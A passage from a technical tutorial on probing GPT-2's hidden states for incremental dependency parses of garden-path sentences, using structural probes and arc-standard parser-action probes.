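# Reading and editing a word-by-word language model's parse of an unfinished sentence

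## Temporary ambiguity and models that read one word at a time

A garden-path sentence begins in a way that suggests one structure, but its later words require another. In "Even though the band left the party went on", most readers have taken "the party" to be what the band left by the time they reach the seventh word. The next word, "went", needs a subject, and "the party" is the only candidate. The sentence therefore means that the band left and the party continued.

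An autoregressive language model predicts each word using only the words before it. One example is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which much of the research in this area uses. After "Even though the band left the party", the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and sensible probabilities depend on the sentence's structure. A new subject should come next if "the party" is the object of "left", but a verb should come next if "the party" is the subject of the main clause. Researchers have therefore asked whether the model represents anything like a partial parse at that point. They have tried to read one out of the vectors that the model computes, and they have changed those vectors to see whether the predictions change accordingly.

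### Three ambiguities

The band sentence comes from *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2022). It has an NP/Z ambiguity, which means that "left" can take a noun phrase (NP) as its object or have no object (Z, for zero). "The party" is the object of "left" on the object reading and the subject of a verb still to come on the subject reading. The word that rules out one of the readings, here "went", is called the disambiguating word. Some continuations, such as "the party that was raging", fit both readings. A comma after "left" removes the ambiguity, so experimenters use the version with the comma as a control.

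In an NP/S ambiguity, the verb can take either a noun phrase (NP) or an embedded sentence (S). "The manager heard the rumour was false" at first seems to say that the manager heard the rumour. As before, "the rumour" can be read as the object of the verb or the subject of a new clause, but here the new clause is part of the first one and describes what the manager heard. The control sentence adds "that" after "heard", which removes the ambiguity.

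The MV/RR ambiguity concerns the verb rather than the noun after it. In Thomas Bever's 1970 example, "The horse raced past the barn fell", "raced" looks like the main verb (MV) until "fell" appears. The reader then has to take "raced" as part of a reduced relative clause (RR), so that the subject means "the horse that was raced past the barn". Including the words "that was" removes the ambiguity.

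### Heads, dependents and arcs

Most work on parses inside language models describes sentence structure with dependency trees. In a dependency tree, the structure of a sentence consists solely of directed links between pairs of words (Jurafsky and Martin, 2021, *Dependency Parsing*). Each link, called an arc, runs from a head to a dependent. Every word has exactly one head, except the root, which is usually the main verb. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "I prefer the morning flight through Denver", the root "prefer" has arcs to "I" and "flight", and "flight" has arcs to "the", "morning" and "Denver".

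At the point of ambiguity, the two readings of the band sentence differ by only one arc. In both, "left" heads "band" and each "the" depends on its own noun. The object reading adds an arc from "left" to "party", while the subject reading leaves "party" without a head until "went" supplies one. Because only one arc differs, the ambiguity in an NP/Z sentence is convenient to look for inside a model. The readings of an NP/S sentence also differ by one arc, from "heard" to "rumour". In the horse sentence, the readings differ in the direction of an arc. "Raced" heads "horse" if it is the main verb, and "horse" heads "raced" if "raced" opens a relative clause.

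### Hidden states, and why they stay as they are

GPT-2 is a transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in *Transformers* as the standard architecture for large language models. It first looks up a vector for each word (strictly, each token, which may be only a piece of a word). A stack of layers then updates these vectors. In each layer, an operation called attention gathers information for each word from its own vector and those of earlier words, weighting some more than others. A small network then processes the result for each word separately. The vector for one word at one layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state of the most recent word into a probability for every possible next word.

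In symbols, the hidden state of word *i* at layer ℓ is

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = f^{(\ell)}\left(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(\ell-1)}\right)$$

and no index on the right-hand side goes above *i*. "Party" is word 7. Its hidden states, at every layer, depend on the first seven words and on nothing else, so they are the same numbers whether the sentence continues with "went on" or with "we stayed".

When the model reads "went", it can't go back and correct the state of "party". It computes new states for "went" that can draw on the old ones, and the states of later words can draw on both. Eisape and colleagues call the states of earlier words static, and they thought it far from obvious how a strictly left-to-right model could use them to support a changing parse. Bidirectional models such as BERT don't have this difficulty, because their state for "party" can depend on "went" from the start.

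### Surprisal in bits and in nats

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a word. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and with natural logarithms it is the nat. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model gives "went" a probability of 1/64 when there is a comma after "left", and 1/1024 when there isn't:

| | Probability of "went" | Surprisal in bits | Surprisal in nats |
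| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With comma | 1/64 | 6 | 4.16 |
| Without comma | 1/1024 | 10 | 6.93 |
| Difference | factor of 16 | 4 | 2.77 |

The difference in the last row is the garden-path effect, the extra surprisal at the disambiguating word when the sentence is ambiguous. One bit is 0.693 nats, and one nat is 1.443 bits. Each extra bit halves the probability, while each extra nat divides it by about 2.72. The choice of unit doesn't change an effect's sign, but the same number represents a much larger effect in nats than in bits. An effect of 3 bits is a factor of 8 in probability, and an effect of 3 nats is a factor of about 20.

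Psycholinguists care about this quantity because of surprisal theory, the hypothesis that the time a reader spends on a word rises in proportion to its surprisal. The theory correctly predicts the direction of human garden-path effects but greatly underestimates their size.

### Questions from the study of human reading

The terms used to describe what happens at "went" are older than neural language models. A serial parser keeps one analysis at a time, while a parallel parser keeps several, with weights. Van Schijndel and Linzen (2021), in *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty*, explain how the two kinds of account treat a garden path. If the reader keeps only one parse, or very few, the correct one is missing when "went" arrives, and the reader has to recover it in a second stage of work. In a fully parallel account, the reader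 has kept the correct parse all along with a low weight, so there is no need for a second stage, and "went" is hard only because it is improbable.

Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, write the parallel account as a sum over parses *s*:

$$P(\text{next word} \mid \text{prefix}) = \sum_s P(\text{next word} \mid s, \text{prefix}) \, P(s \mid \text{prefix})$$

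The invented numbers above fit this formula if the subject reading has all the weight with the comma and a weight of 1/16 without it. "Went" has a probability of 1/64 on the subject reading and roughly zero on the object reading, so its probability without the comma is 1/16 × 1/64 = 1/1024. In this simple case, the garden-path effect is the negative logarithm of the weight that the surviving parse had before the disambiguating word. A strictly serial parser that had committed to the object reading would give "went" a probability near zero.

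Human data have not settled which account is right. Wagers and Dillon (2025), in *Sentence Processing*, say that the cause of disambiguation difficulty is still debated. They suggest that the two views may describe one system at different levels, surprisal at the level of computation and revision at the level of algorithm. The accounts are hard to tell apart partly because a serial parser that picks its analysis at random, favouring the more likely one, can look much like a parallel parser when experimenters average over many readers.

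*Against Repair-Based Reanalysis in Sentence Comprehension* (Grodner, Gibson and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes two ways of reaching the right analysis once the wrong one has failed. Repair edits the old structure. In the band sentence, it would cut the arc from "left" to "party", find a new place for "party", and attach "went". Reprocessing reanalyzes the input by running the ordinary parsing operations again over some of the words. A serial parser might do this by backing up to a marked choice point, while a parallel parser may only need to promote an analysis it already has.

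Grodner and colleagues favour reprocessing, partly because repair needs operations that first-pass parsing never uses, such as deciding which old link to cut. Some sentences also seem to force reprocessing. In "The warehouse fires cause a lot of damage", the first three words are a noun phrase, but in "The warehouse fires many employees each spring", they are a subject and its verb, and there is hardly any old structure to repair. Grodner and colleagues also point out that the choice between repair and reprocessing is logically independent of the choice between serial and parallel parsing, although people who defend serial parsing often assume repair.

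Revision may also be incomplete. Christianson et al. (2001) found that part of the first misreading often persists in readers' interpretation of the full sentence. For example, a reader who finishes Wagers and Dillon's sentence "As we embraced the diva belted out La vie en rose" may still believe that we embraced the diva.

All of these ideas need adjustment to apply to a transformer. Literal repair is impossible because it would mean overwriting the state of "party". The model can't reread the words either, although at every layer the computation for "went" can use the states of all the earlier words. If a transformer revises a parse, the revision must be in the states of "went" and the words after it.

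### Syntactic state inferred from surprisal

The behavioural starting point is *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (2019), in which Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues treated language models as psychologists treat participants, building controlled sentences and measuring surprisal. They were looking for syntactic state, which they had defined in an earlier version of the work, *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects* (2018), as a representation of the syntactic events that may have occurred, those now unfolding and those yet to come. For example, anyone who has read "As the doctor studied the textbook" should know that they are inside a subordinate clause and that a main clause must follow.

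The 2019 study inferred such a state entirely from predictions. If a word would have high surprisal only for a system that expected some other structure, then finding high surprisal there is evidence of that expectation. The doctor sentence already showed that a model can have only half of the relevant knowledge. All four models that Futrell and colleagues tested gave the main clause a higher probability when "As" had opened the sentence, but only two penalised a sentence that began with "As" and ended without a main clause.

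Three of the four models were LSTMs, recurrent networks that carry memory from word to word and have no built-in tree structure. The fourth, a recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG), builds an explicit parse as it predicts words. It learned from the Penn Treebank, about a million words of text with syntactic annotation. TinyLSTM learned from the same words without the trees, so that comparing the two would separate the effect of architecture from that of data.

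For the NP/Z ambiguity they wrote 32 items on the pattern of "When the dog scratched the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle". They varied whether a comma followed the first verb, and whether that verb was one like "scratched", which can take an object, or one like "struggled", which can't. After "struggled", a parser should have no reason to attach "the vet" as an object, with or without the comma. A model that represents this difference between the verbs, and retains it over the six words before "took off", should show a smaller garden-path effect with "struggled" than with "scratched".

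All four models gave "took off" a higher surprisal without the comma. Only the two LSTMs with large training sets showed a reliably smaller effect after the intransitive verb:

| Model | Type | Training data (tokens) | Smaller NP/Z effect after an intransitive verb | MV/RR effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JRNN | LSTM | about 800 million | yes | 1.9 bits |
| GRNN | LSTM | about 90 million | yes | 3.6 bits |
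| RNNG | explicit parser | about 1 million | not reliably | 2.8 bits |
| TinyLSTM | LSTM | about 1 million | not reliably | 0.3 bits |

The MV/RR column supports the idea that explicit structure helps when data are scarce, since the RNNG shows a sizeable effect and TinyLSTM shows almost none. The transitivity column suggests that models need a lot of text to learn about particular verbs, whatever their architecture.

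Futrell and colleagues also lengthened the ambiguous stretch, from "the book" to "the book describing Babylon in ancient times". The garden-path effect shrank in GRNN and TinyLSTM, and they took this as a sign that the models were gradually losing track of the state. They contrasted this with earlier studies in which people had more trouble after a longer ambiguity. That contrast now looks doubtful. *Revisiting Real-Time Digging-In Effects* (Maina-Kilaas and Levy, 2026) tested 16 newer transformers of up to 7 billion parameters on NP/Z sentences. The models still showed a garden-path effect, and it was again slightly smaller after longer ambiguities. In human readers, the effect did not reliably increase with length, and when the disambiguating word fell in mid-sentence, it tended to shrink, as in the models.

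*Garden Path Recovery in Causal and Masked Language Models* (Baitalik and Datta, 2026) reports how much surprisal at the disambiguating word differs between garden-path and control sentences for GPT-2 models. Of the 100 sentence pairs tested, 41 were NP/Z. On those pairs, the mean difference was 5.86 for GPT-2 (95% confidence interval 5.14 to 6.57) and 6.50 for the larger GPT-2-medium (5.71 to 7.33). The paper doesn't name the unit. For GPT-2, the ambiguity makes the disambiguating word about 58 times less probable if the unit is bits, or about 350 times less probable if it is nats.

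The effects on the other two constructions, NP/S and MV/RR, were positive but much smaller, and the published averages imply a mean of roughly 0.9 across their pairs. The ranking varies between language models, since van Schijndel and Linzen's LSTM surprisals predicted a larger slowdown for NP/S than for NP/Z. Baitalik and Datta also had to drop two of their four autoregressive models, both from the Pythia family, because the scores contained suspicious repeated values, so the figures come from two closely related models. Still, GPT-2's predictions show the clearest disruption on NP/Z, which makes it a sensible construction for studying the model's internals.

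### Why look inside at all

Surprisal is one number per word, and very different mechanisms can produce the same number. The probability of 1/1024 in the invented example could come from a model with two weighted parses, or from one that holds only the object reading and reserves a little probability for words that don't fit. It might also come from a model with no parse at all that uses word statistics, because verbs seldom come straight after "left the party".

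Futrell and colleagues' results give reasons for caution. The RNNG has a parse by construction, but its surprisals did not reliably reflect the difference between "scratched" and "struggled". The large LSTMs' surprisals did reflect it, although those models have no built-in parse. "The woman given the sandwich from the kitchen tripped on the carpet" is unambiguous because "given" can't be a main verb. JRNN, GRNN and the RNNG all still showed a garden-path effect at "tripped", so such an effect doesn't guarantee that the sentence was temporarily ambiguous.

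Recovery is even harder to infer from behaviour. In the 2018 version, Futrell and colleagues proposed measuring surprisal at the words after the disambiguating word. They reasoned that if it matched the control, the network had revised its analysis, and if it stayed high, the network had either not revised or fallen into a confused state. In the MV/RR experiment, surprisal was instead higher in the controls with "who was", which neither possibility would predict.

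Comparing hidden states directly provides a little more information. Baitalik and Datta measured how much the states at the disambiguating word differed between each garden-path sentence and its control. Apart from the initial word vectors, the states differed most, on average, around layer 5 in GPT-2 and layer 17 in GPT-2-medium. But the paired sentences differ in their wording or punctuation as well as in their likely parse, and the distance between two vectors doesn't separate these effects.

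Probes and interventions address the problem more directly. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's hidden states to predict some property of the sentence, such as whether an arc joins "left" and "party". In an intervention, researchers change those hidden states partway through the model's computation and measure how the next-word predictions change. Eisape and colleagues used both on the band sentence, because a probe that succeeds may have found information that the model never uses.

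## Describing a half-read sentence with a parser's stack

A hidden state is a list of numbers, so anyone looking for a parse in hidden states must first decide how numbers could represent the parse's arcs. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, used distances to do this. They designed their probe for complete sentences and tested it on two bidirectional models, BERT and ELMo.

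### Trees as distances

The distance between two words in a dependency tree is the number of arcs on the path between them, whatever the arcs' direction. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* (2019) gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". In the tree, "chef" is one arc from "was", while "store" is four arcs away, even though it comes right before "was" in the sentence.

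The probe looks for a way to measure distance between hidden states that reproduces these counts:

$$d_B(i,j) = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

Here *h*<sub>i</sub> and *h*<sub>j</sub> are the states of two words at the same layer, and *B* is a matrix that projects them into a smaller space, often of 64 dimensions. The language model stays as it is, and training changes only *B*. The training sentences come with their correct trees, and the procedure picks the *B* that minimises the average error:

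$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d_T(i,j) - d_B(i,j) \right|$$

where |*s*| is the number of words in sentence *s*, and *d*<sub>T</sub> is the distance in the correct tree.

To get a tree for a new sentence, one computes the distance between every pair of words and finds the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. If the distances were perfect, this would be the right tree without its arrows, and *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) points out that having the distances in the right order, from shortest to longest, would be enough. Another linear map provides the arrows by estimating how deep each word is in the tree, with the shallower word of each linked pair taken as the head.

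### GPT-2's tree before and after "went"

Eisape and colleagues found that the structural probe did almost as well on GPT-2 as on bidirectional models of similar size. For GPT-2-XL, the largest version, the rank correlation between probe distances and tree distances was .85, the same as for BERT-base. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), Agarwal, Jian and colleagues later obtained closely matching layer-by-layer scores for the smallest and largest GPT-2.

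This seems odd at first, because later words can change the correct tree but not GPT-2's earlier states. On the object reading of the band sentence, "left" and "party" are one step apart. In the finished sentence with "went on", they are two steps apart, because the path runs through "went". The probe gives the same distance in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one.

The tree can still be correct both before and after "went". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probe puts "left" and "party" at a distance of 1.5, and that this is the shortest link between "the party" and the words before it. The spanning tree then includes the link, which gives the object reading. When "went" is added, its distance is 1.0 from "party" and 1.2 from "left". The three words form a triangle, and a minimum spanning tree never uses the longest side of a triangle, so it drops the link between "left"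 and "party" and connects each of them to "went", as the subject reading requires. This change happens only if both new distances are shorter than the old one. If "went" were 2.0 from "left", the tree would keep the old link and attach "went" to "party".

Eisape and colleagues found this pattern in the smallest GPT-2. Up to "the party", the probe's tree attached "party" to "left". The state for "went" then fell between the states for those two words, and the tree switched to the subject reading even though no earlier state had changed. Their first hypothesis from this was that the early states preserve enough uncertainty for later states to change which links the tree contains.

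The demonstration uses one pair of sentences, and part of the result could come from a bias in the probe. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, and tested them on natural text and on sentences that varied one property at a time. The probes tended to link words that were close together. When adverbs pushed a verb three words away from its subject, accuracy on that link dropped by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single noun between the subject and verb could also mislead the probes. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", a variant of the probe that also recovers the direction and type of each link tended to link the verb to both "keys" and "cabinet", and it produced more wrong parses than right ones. Accuracy also fell for deeply nested links, and at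 a depth of ten it was no better than using the raw hidden states without any training.

Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several causes. Most links in the training text join neighbouring words, the models may encode syntax in a way no linear map can capture, and the models themselves may make some of the errors. Overall, the probes still beat both the raw states and a baseline that used only word positions. How predictable the words were hardly affected the probes' accuracy, which is reassuring for garden-path sentences, where the important word is surprising.

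In the band sentence, "went" comes directly after "party", so a bias towards linking neighbouring words would favour that link whatever GPT-2 had computed. The link between "went" and "left" is better evidence, because those words are three positions apart and probes recover that type of link badly. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) scored each grammatical relation separately. They found that in BERT-base the relation between a main verb and the verb of an adverbial clause, as in "went" and "left", was among the worst recovered. Relations about as common did far better, so rarity wasn't the reason. Across 42 relations, three properties accounted for about 74% of the variation in accuracy: the average distance between the two words, the spread of that distance, and how varied the head words were. Accuracy also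 fell steeply over the first few words of distance in all five models tested, including GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J-6B.

A good probe score is also a poor guide to how well a model handles grammar. Agarwal and colleagues compared probe scores for 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters with the models' results on BLiMP, a benchmark that checks whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Structural probe scores explained about 5% of the variation between models, which was not statistically significant. On some of the hardest sets, they checked whether the probe had found the link that mattered, such as the one from subject to verb in an agreement test. The probe's success matched the model's success on the same sentence pair only 40 to 60% of the time. A particular model may still use the structure a probe finds, but a correct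 tree from a probe, such as the one for the band sentence, is weak evidence about what drives the model's predictions.

### Why a spanning tree is not enough

Even a perfect structural probe would be the wrong tool for a half-read sentence, and Eisape and colleagues give two reasons. One is that a spanning tree connects every word, so it cannot leave a position open. On the subject reading, "Even though the band left the party" is still in two unconnected pieces, which a spanning tree cannot represent whatever distances the probe predicts. The probe attached "party" to "left" before "went", but it could not have produced the subject reading. The attachment is therefore consistent with GPT-2's known preference for the object reading, but only weak evidence for it.

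The other reason is that distances are not probabilities. GPT-2's behaviour is consistent with a parallel parser that gives each reading a weight, but a distance of 1.5 between "left" and "party" doesn't translate into such a weight. Eisape and colleagues note that one could turn summed distances into probabilities by treating the sum as an energy and normalising over all the alternatives, but the result would still be a distribution over complete trees.

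Probe distances also vary for reasons other than the number of arcs. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) measured the distance between a subject and its verb in questions such as "What did she see him eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" In both, the two words are adjacent and one arc apart. But in all 13 models they tested, which had 1 to 27 billion parameters, the distance was shorter in the second type of question at most layers. Chen and Chin attribute this to a kind of clause structure that dependency trees leave out. A slightly longer distance between "left" and "party" could therefore have causes other than a lower weight for the object reading.

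### A stack and three actions

Eisape and colleagues replaced the spanning tree with the record of a parser at work. They chose the arc-standard parser, which reads from left to right and stores unfinished pieces on a stack. Each item on the stack is a word together with everything already attached below it, and the parser can only connect the top two items. It begins with an artificial word, ROOT, and has three actions:

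- **LEFT-ARC** makes the top word the head of the word below it, and removes the lower word from the stack.
- **RIGHT-ARC** makes the lower word the head of the top word, and removes the top word.
- **GEN** generates the next word and puts it on top.

Jurafsky and Martin describe the same parser but replace GEN with SHIFT, which takes the next word from a list instead of generating it. The difference is small for a probe, because the sentence already exists and GEN only brings in its next word. Arcs are permanent, and a word that has received its head is no longer available for further arcs. The parser has finished when only ROOT remains.

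This is how it handles a slightly shorter opening, "When the band left the party":

| Action | New arc | Stack afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| start | | [ROOT] |
| GEN "When" | | [ROOT, When] |
| GEN "the" | | [ROOT, When, the] |
| GEN "band" | | [ROOT, When, the, band] |
| LEFT-ARC | band → the | [ROOT, When, band] |
| GEN "left" | | [ROOT, When, band, left] |
| LEFT-ARC | left → band | [ROOT, When, left] |
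| LEFT-ARC | left → When | [ROOT, left] |
| GEN "the" | | [ROOT, left, the] |
| GEN "party" | | [ROOT, left, the, party] |
| LEFT-ARC | party → the | [ROOT, left, party] |

After ten actions, "left" and "party" are side by side on the stack with no arc between them, and neither has a head. A spanning tree can't represent this.

The readings now part company. RIGHT-ARC makes "party" the object of "left". GEN leaves "party" on the stack, where a later verb can claim it as a subject:

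| | Object reading ("we stayed") | Subject reading ("went on") |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next action | RIGHT-ARC (left → party) | GEN "went" |
| Stack | [ROOT, left] | [ROOT, left, party, went] |
| Following actions | GEN "we", GEN "stayed", LEFT-ARC (stayed → we) | LEFT-ARC (went → party) |
| Stack | [ROOT, left, stayed] | [ROOT, left, went] |
| Then | LEFT-ARC (stayed → left) | LEFT-ARC (went → left) |
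| Stack | [ROOT, stayed] | [ROOT, went] |

A serial parser that chooses RIGHT-ARC follows the garden path. It removes "party" from the stack, so "party" can't become the subject of "went" when that word arrives. The parser still finishes the parse, because it has no rule that a verb must have a subject. It attaches "left" to "went" and produces a tree in which the band left the party and "went" has no subject.

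The sequence of actions so far determines the partial structure, so Eisape and colleagues define the parse state as that sequence. If each action has a probability, the weight of a partial parse is the product of its actions' probabilities. This representation supplies the open positions and weights that the structural probe lacks. The method covers only trees whose arcs don't cross, because arc-standard can't build any others.

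### GEN fits both readings

The fork is less clean than it looks in the table. In arc-standard, a word leaves the stack as soon as it gets its head, so the parser can't attach an object until the object has all its own dependents. In "When the band left the party that was raging", the relative clause depends on "party". If the parser performed RIGHT-ARC straight after "party", that word would leave the stack before "raging" could attach to it. The parser has to choose GEN instead, even if "the party" will be the object of "left".

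From [ROOT, left, party], the parser generates "that", "was" and "raging". Two LEFT-ARCs attach "that" and "was" to "raging", and a RIGHT-ARC attaches "raging" to "party". The stack is then [ROOT, left, party] again, and the parser has the same choice as before. The issue also arises in sentences without a garden path, such as "Book the flight through Houston". In Jurafsky and Martin's trace of this sentence, the parser reaches a stack with "book" and "flight" on top. Although "flight" is plainly the object, the correct action is SHIFT, because "Houston" still has to attach to "flight".

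RIGHT-ARC at the fork therefore implies the object reading, but GEN doesn't imply the subject reading. With the stack at [ROOT, left, party],

$$P(\text{GEN}) = P(\text{subject reading}) + P(\text{object reading, with more to attach to "party"})$$

Suppose a reader of the fragment assigns a probability of 0.15 to the subject reading, 0.60 to an object that ends at "party", and 0.25 to an object with a modifier still to come. GEN then has a probability of 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40, and more than half of that comes from the object reading. The probability of GEN is therefore only an upper limit on the probability of the subject reading. GEN could also become more likely because relative clauses had become more likely, with no change in how "left" and "party" relate.

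Eisape and colleagues use the arc from "left" to "party" as the first action that separates the two parses. This works for complete parses in which nothing modifies "party". In an unfinished sentence, a low probability for the arc can mean either that the subject reading is likely or that the noun phrase may not be over. The same ambiguity affects any attempt to make a model favour the subject reading by pushing its states towards GEN.

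### Attaching the object at once

The arc-eager parser doesn't have this problem. *Incrementality in Deterministic Dependency Parsing* (Nivre, 2004) compares it with arc-standard. The arc-eager parser looks at the top word of the stack and the next input word, and has four actions. LEFT-ARC makes the next word the head of the top word and removes the top word from the stack. RIGHT-ARC makes the top word the head of the next word and puts the next word on the stack. SHIFT puts the next word on the stack without adding an arc, and REDUCE removes a top word that already has a head.

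When "party" is the next word and "left" is on top of the stack, RIGHT-ARC gives the object reading and SHIFT gives the subject reading. Both actions leave "party" on the stack, where it can still take a relative clause, so the choice between them no longer depends on whether a modifier follows. But the parser has to choose earlier, as soon as it reaches "party". If it chooses RIGHT-ARC, "went" can't become the head of "party", because no word may have two heads.

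Nivre's analysis also explains why arc-standard treats the two cases alike. To find out whether a parser of this kind could keep everything it had read in one connected structure, he went through the seven possible trees of three words without crossing arcs. In one of them, the first word heads the second and the second heads the third, as "left" heads "party" and "party" heads "raging". Arc-standard can't connect the first two words until it has read the third, but arc-eager can. In another, the first two words both depend on the third, as "left" and "party" both depend on "went". No parser of this type can connect the first two words before reading the third, because an arc can only join a word to its head. Arc-standard therefore uses GEN both before a modified object, where arc-eager would avoid the delay, and before a new subject, where the delay is unavoidable.

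Unconnected pieces are common in ordinary text, too. When Nivre ran an arc-eager parser on 613 Swedish sentences, 31% of its 16,545 intermediate states had two or more separate pieces on the stack.

Eisape and colleagues acknowledge that another system's actions, such as arc-eager's, might suit incremental structure better than the arc-standard actions they used. There is reason to think so for NP/Z sentences, because the arc-eager choice at "party" corresponds to the two readings and the arc-standard choice doesn't.

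### Small and large structures across layers

Arc-standard builds trees from the bottom up: it completes "the party" before it attaches the phrase to a verb. A transformer might build structure in a similar order from layer to layer, and Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational Probing*, tested this with structural probes. They separated small structures, such as the inside of a subject or object phrase, from the large structure formed by the main verb and its direct dependents. For each kind they computed an expected layer, which is an average of the layer numbers weighted by how much each layer improves the probe's score:

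$$E[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell \, \left(S(\ell) - S(\ell-1)\right)}{\sum_{\ell} \left(S(\ell) - S(\ell-1)\right)}$$

where *S*(ℓ) is the share of correct links when the probe can use the layers up to ℓ. If half of the improvement came at layer 2 and half at layer 6, the expected layer would be 4.

On single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, both sizes of BERT showed the bottom-up order, with small structures in lower layers and the main verb's links in higher ones. GPT-2 did not show this order. In its small and medium versions, the expected layers for small and large structures were close together, so the two kinds of structure seem to develop in parallel. Vigneaux and colleagues report that deeper layers are more likely to recover links between distant words. Agarwal and colleagues found that, for most models, the structural probe worked best on a layer in the first half of the network.

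Someya and colleagues also suggest that there is a best time to assemble the large structure. When the models preferred the wrong verb form in an agreement test, BERT-base had linked subject and verb unusually early and BERT-large unusually late. But this is weak evidence, because the models failed on only 16 and 17 of the 1,000 test items.

The parallel pattern in GPT-2 isn't evidence against a stack, because Someya and colleagues compared layers for whole sentences, while an arc-standard parser takes its actions as the words arrive. They say their method can't follow how an autoregressive model builds structure word by word. To do that, a probe has to predict the parser's actions from the model's states at the words read so far.

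## Three probes that predict parser actions from hidden states

Eisape and colleagues trained three action probes on GPT-2, each based on a different hypothesis about how the model might represent a partial parse. Each probe takes hidden states from GPT-2, whose weights stay fixed, and learns to assign a probability to each arc-standard action: GEN, which brings in the next word, and LEFT-ARC and RIGHT-ARC, which connect the top two items on the stack.

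The training data came from the Penn Treebank. Every tree without crossing arcs has a series of actions that builds it, and the probes learned to predict that series one action at a time. Eisape and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and GPT-2-XL, with about 1.5 billion. GPT-2 never reads the artificial word ROOT, so each probe also learned its own vector for it.

In the formulas below, *s*<sub>1</sub> is the top item on the stack and *s*<sub>2</sub> is the item under it. An item can be a whole phrase, but the probes represent it only by the hidden state of its head word. If the stack is [ROOT, left, party], *h*<sub>s1</sub> is the hidden state of "party" and *h*<sub>s2</sub> is the hidden state of "left".

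### The geometric probe

The geometric probe tests the hypothesis that the distances and depths of the structural probe are enough to choose the parser's next action. If the top two words are far apart, there is probably no arc between them, and the parser should bring in another word:

$$P(\text{GEN}) = \sigma\left(\frac{\delta_B(h_{s_1}, h_{s_2}) - \tau}{\beta}\right)$$

Here δ<sub>B</sub> is the distance between the two states after projection by the matrix *B*, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. GEN has a probability of one half when the distance equals the threshold τ. A smaller β makes the probability change more sharply around that point.

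The two arcs share the remaining probability according to depth, which is the length of a word's projected state. The shallower word should be the head:

$$P(\text{LEFT-ARC}) = (1 - P(\text{GEN})) \; \sigma\left(\frac{\lVert B h_{s_2} \rVert - \lVert B h_{s_1} \rVert}{\beta}\right)$$

$$P(\text{RIGHT-ARC}) = (1 - P(\text{GEN})) \; \sigma\left(\frac{\lVert B h_{s_1} \rVert - \lVert B h_{s_2} \rVert}{\beta}\right)$$

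Eisape and colleagues print the two depths in the opposite order. That must be a mistake, because it would make the deeper word the head, but their explanation in words makes it the dependent.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that "left" and "party" are 1.5 apart, with depths of 1 and 2, and that τ is 2 and β is 0.5. GEN then has probability σ(−1) = 0.27, RIGHT-ARC has 0.73 × σ(2) = 0.64, and LEFT-ARC has the remaining 0.09. The most probable action is therefore RIGHT-ARC, which corresponds to the object reading.

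The matrix *B* starts from the values that best predict tree distances and depths, and training on actions then adjusts it. But accurate distances don't always lead to the correct action. In "Book the flight through Houston", the accurate distance between "book" and "flight" is short, although the correct action when "flight" arrives is GEN. More accurate distances will therefore make this probe assign a higher probability to attaching "flight" too early.

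### The MLP probe

The MLP probe drops the assumption about geometry. Its hypothesis is that the states of the top two stack items contain what the parser needs, in whatever form. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a small feedforward network, reads the two states side by side:

$$P(a) \propto \exp\left(e_a^{\top} \, \text{MLP}([h_{s_1}, h_{s_2}]) + b_a\right)$$

For each action *a*, the probe learns a vector *e*<sub>a</sub> and a number *b*<sub>a</sub>, then scales the results for the three actions so they sum to 1. The network has three layers and is as wide as GPT-2's hidden state, which has 768 numbers in the smallest version.

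Like the geometric probe, the MLP probe gives the same probabilities at any two points in a sentence where the same words are on top of the stack, because GPT-2's states for those words don't change. The stack is [ROOT, left, party] both before and after "that was raging", but on the object reading the correct action changes from GEN to RIGHT-ARC. In training, either probe can only learn a compromise between the two actions that reflects how often such nouns have modifiers. The probability of GEN at this stack therefore mixes two moments in the parse as well as two readings.

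### The no-stack probe

The no-stack probe gets no stack from outside. It uses the states of all the words so far, together with a record of the actions already taken:

$$v_j = \text{RNN}(v_{j-1}, a_j), \qquad \tilde{h} = \text{Attention}(h_{<t}, v_j), \qquad P(a) \propto \exp\left(e_a^{\top} \, \text{MLP}([\tilde{h}, v_j]) + b_a\right)$$

A small recurrent network condenses the past actions into a vector *v*<sub>j</sub>. (Eisape and colleagues call it an LSTM in their formula and a GRU with 200 units in their appendix.) Attention uses that vector to weight each earlier word's state, and an MLP turns the weighted average and *v*<sub>j</sub> into action probabilities.

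This probe can distinguish the moment before "that was raging" from the moment after it because the action history differs. Its name is a little misleading, since the past actions fully determine what is on the stack. The recurrent network could in principle track the stack, but it would have to learn how. Eisape and colleagues had the resources to train this probe only on the smallest GPT-2.

### From action probabilities to a parse

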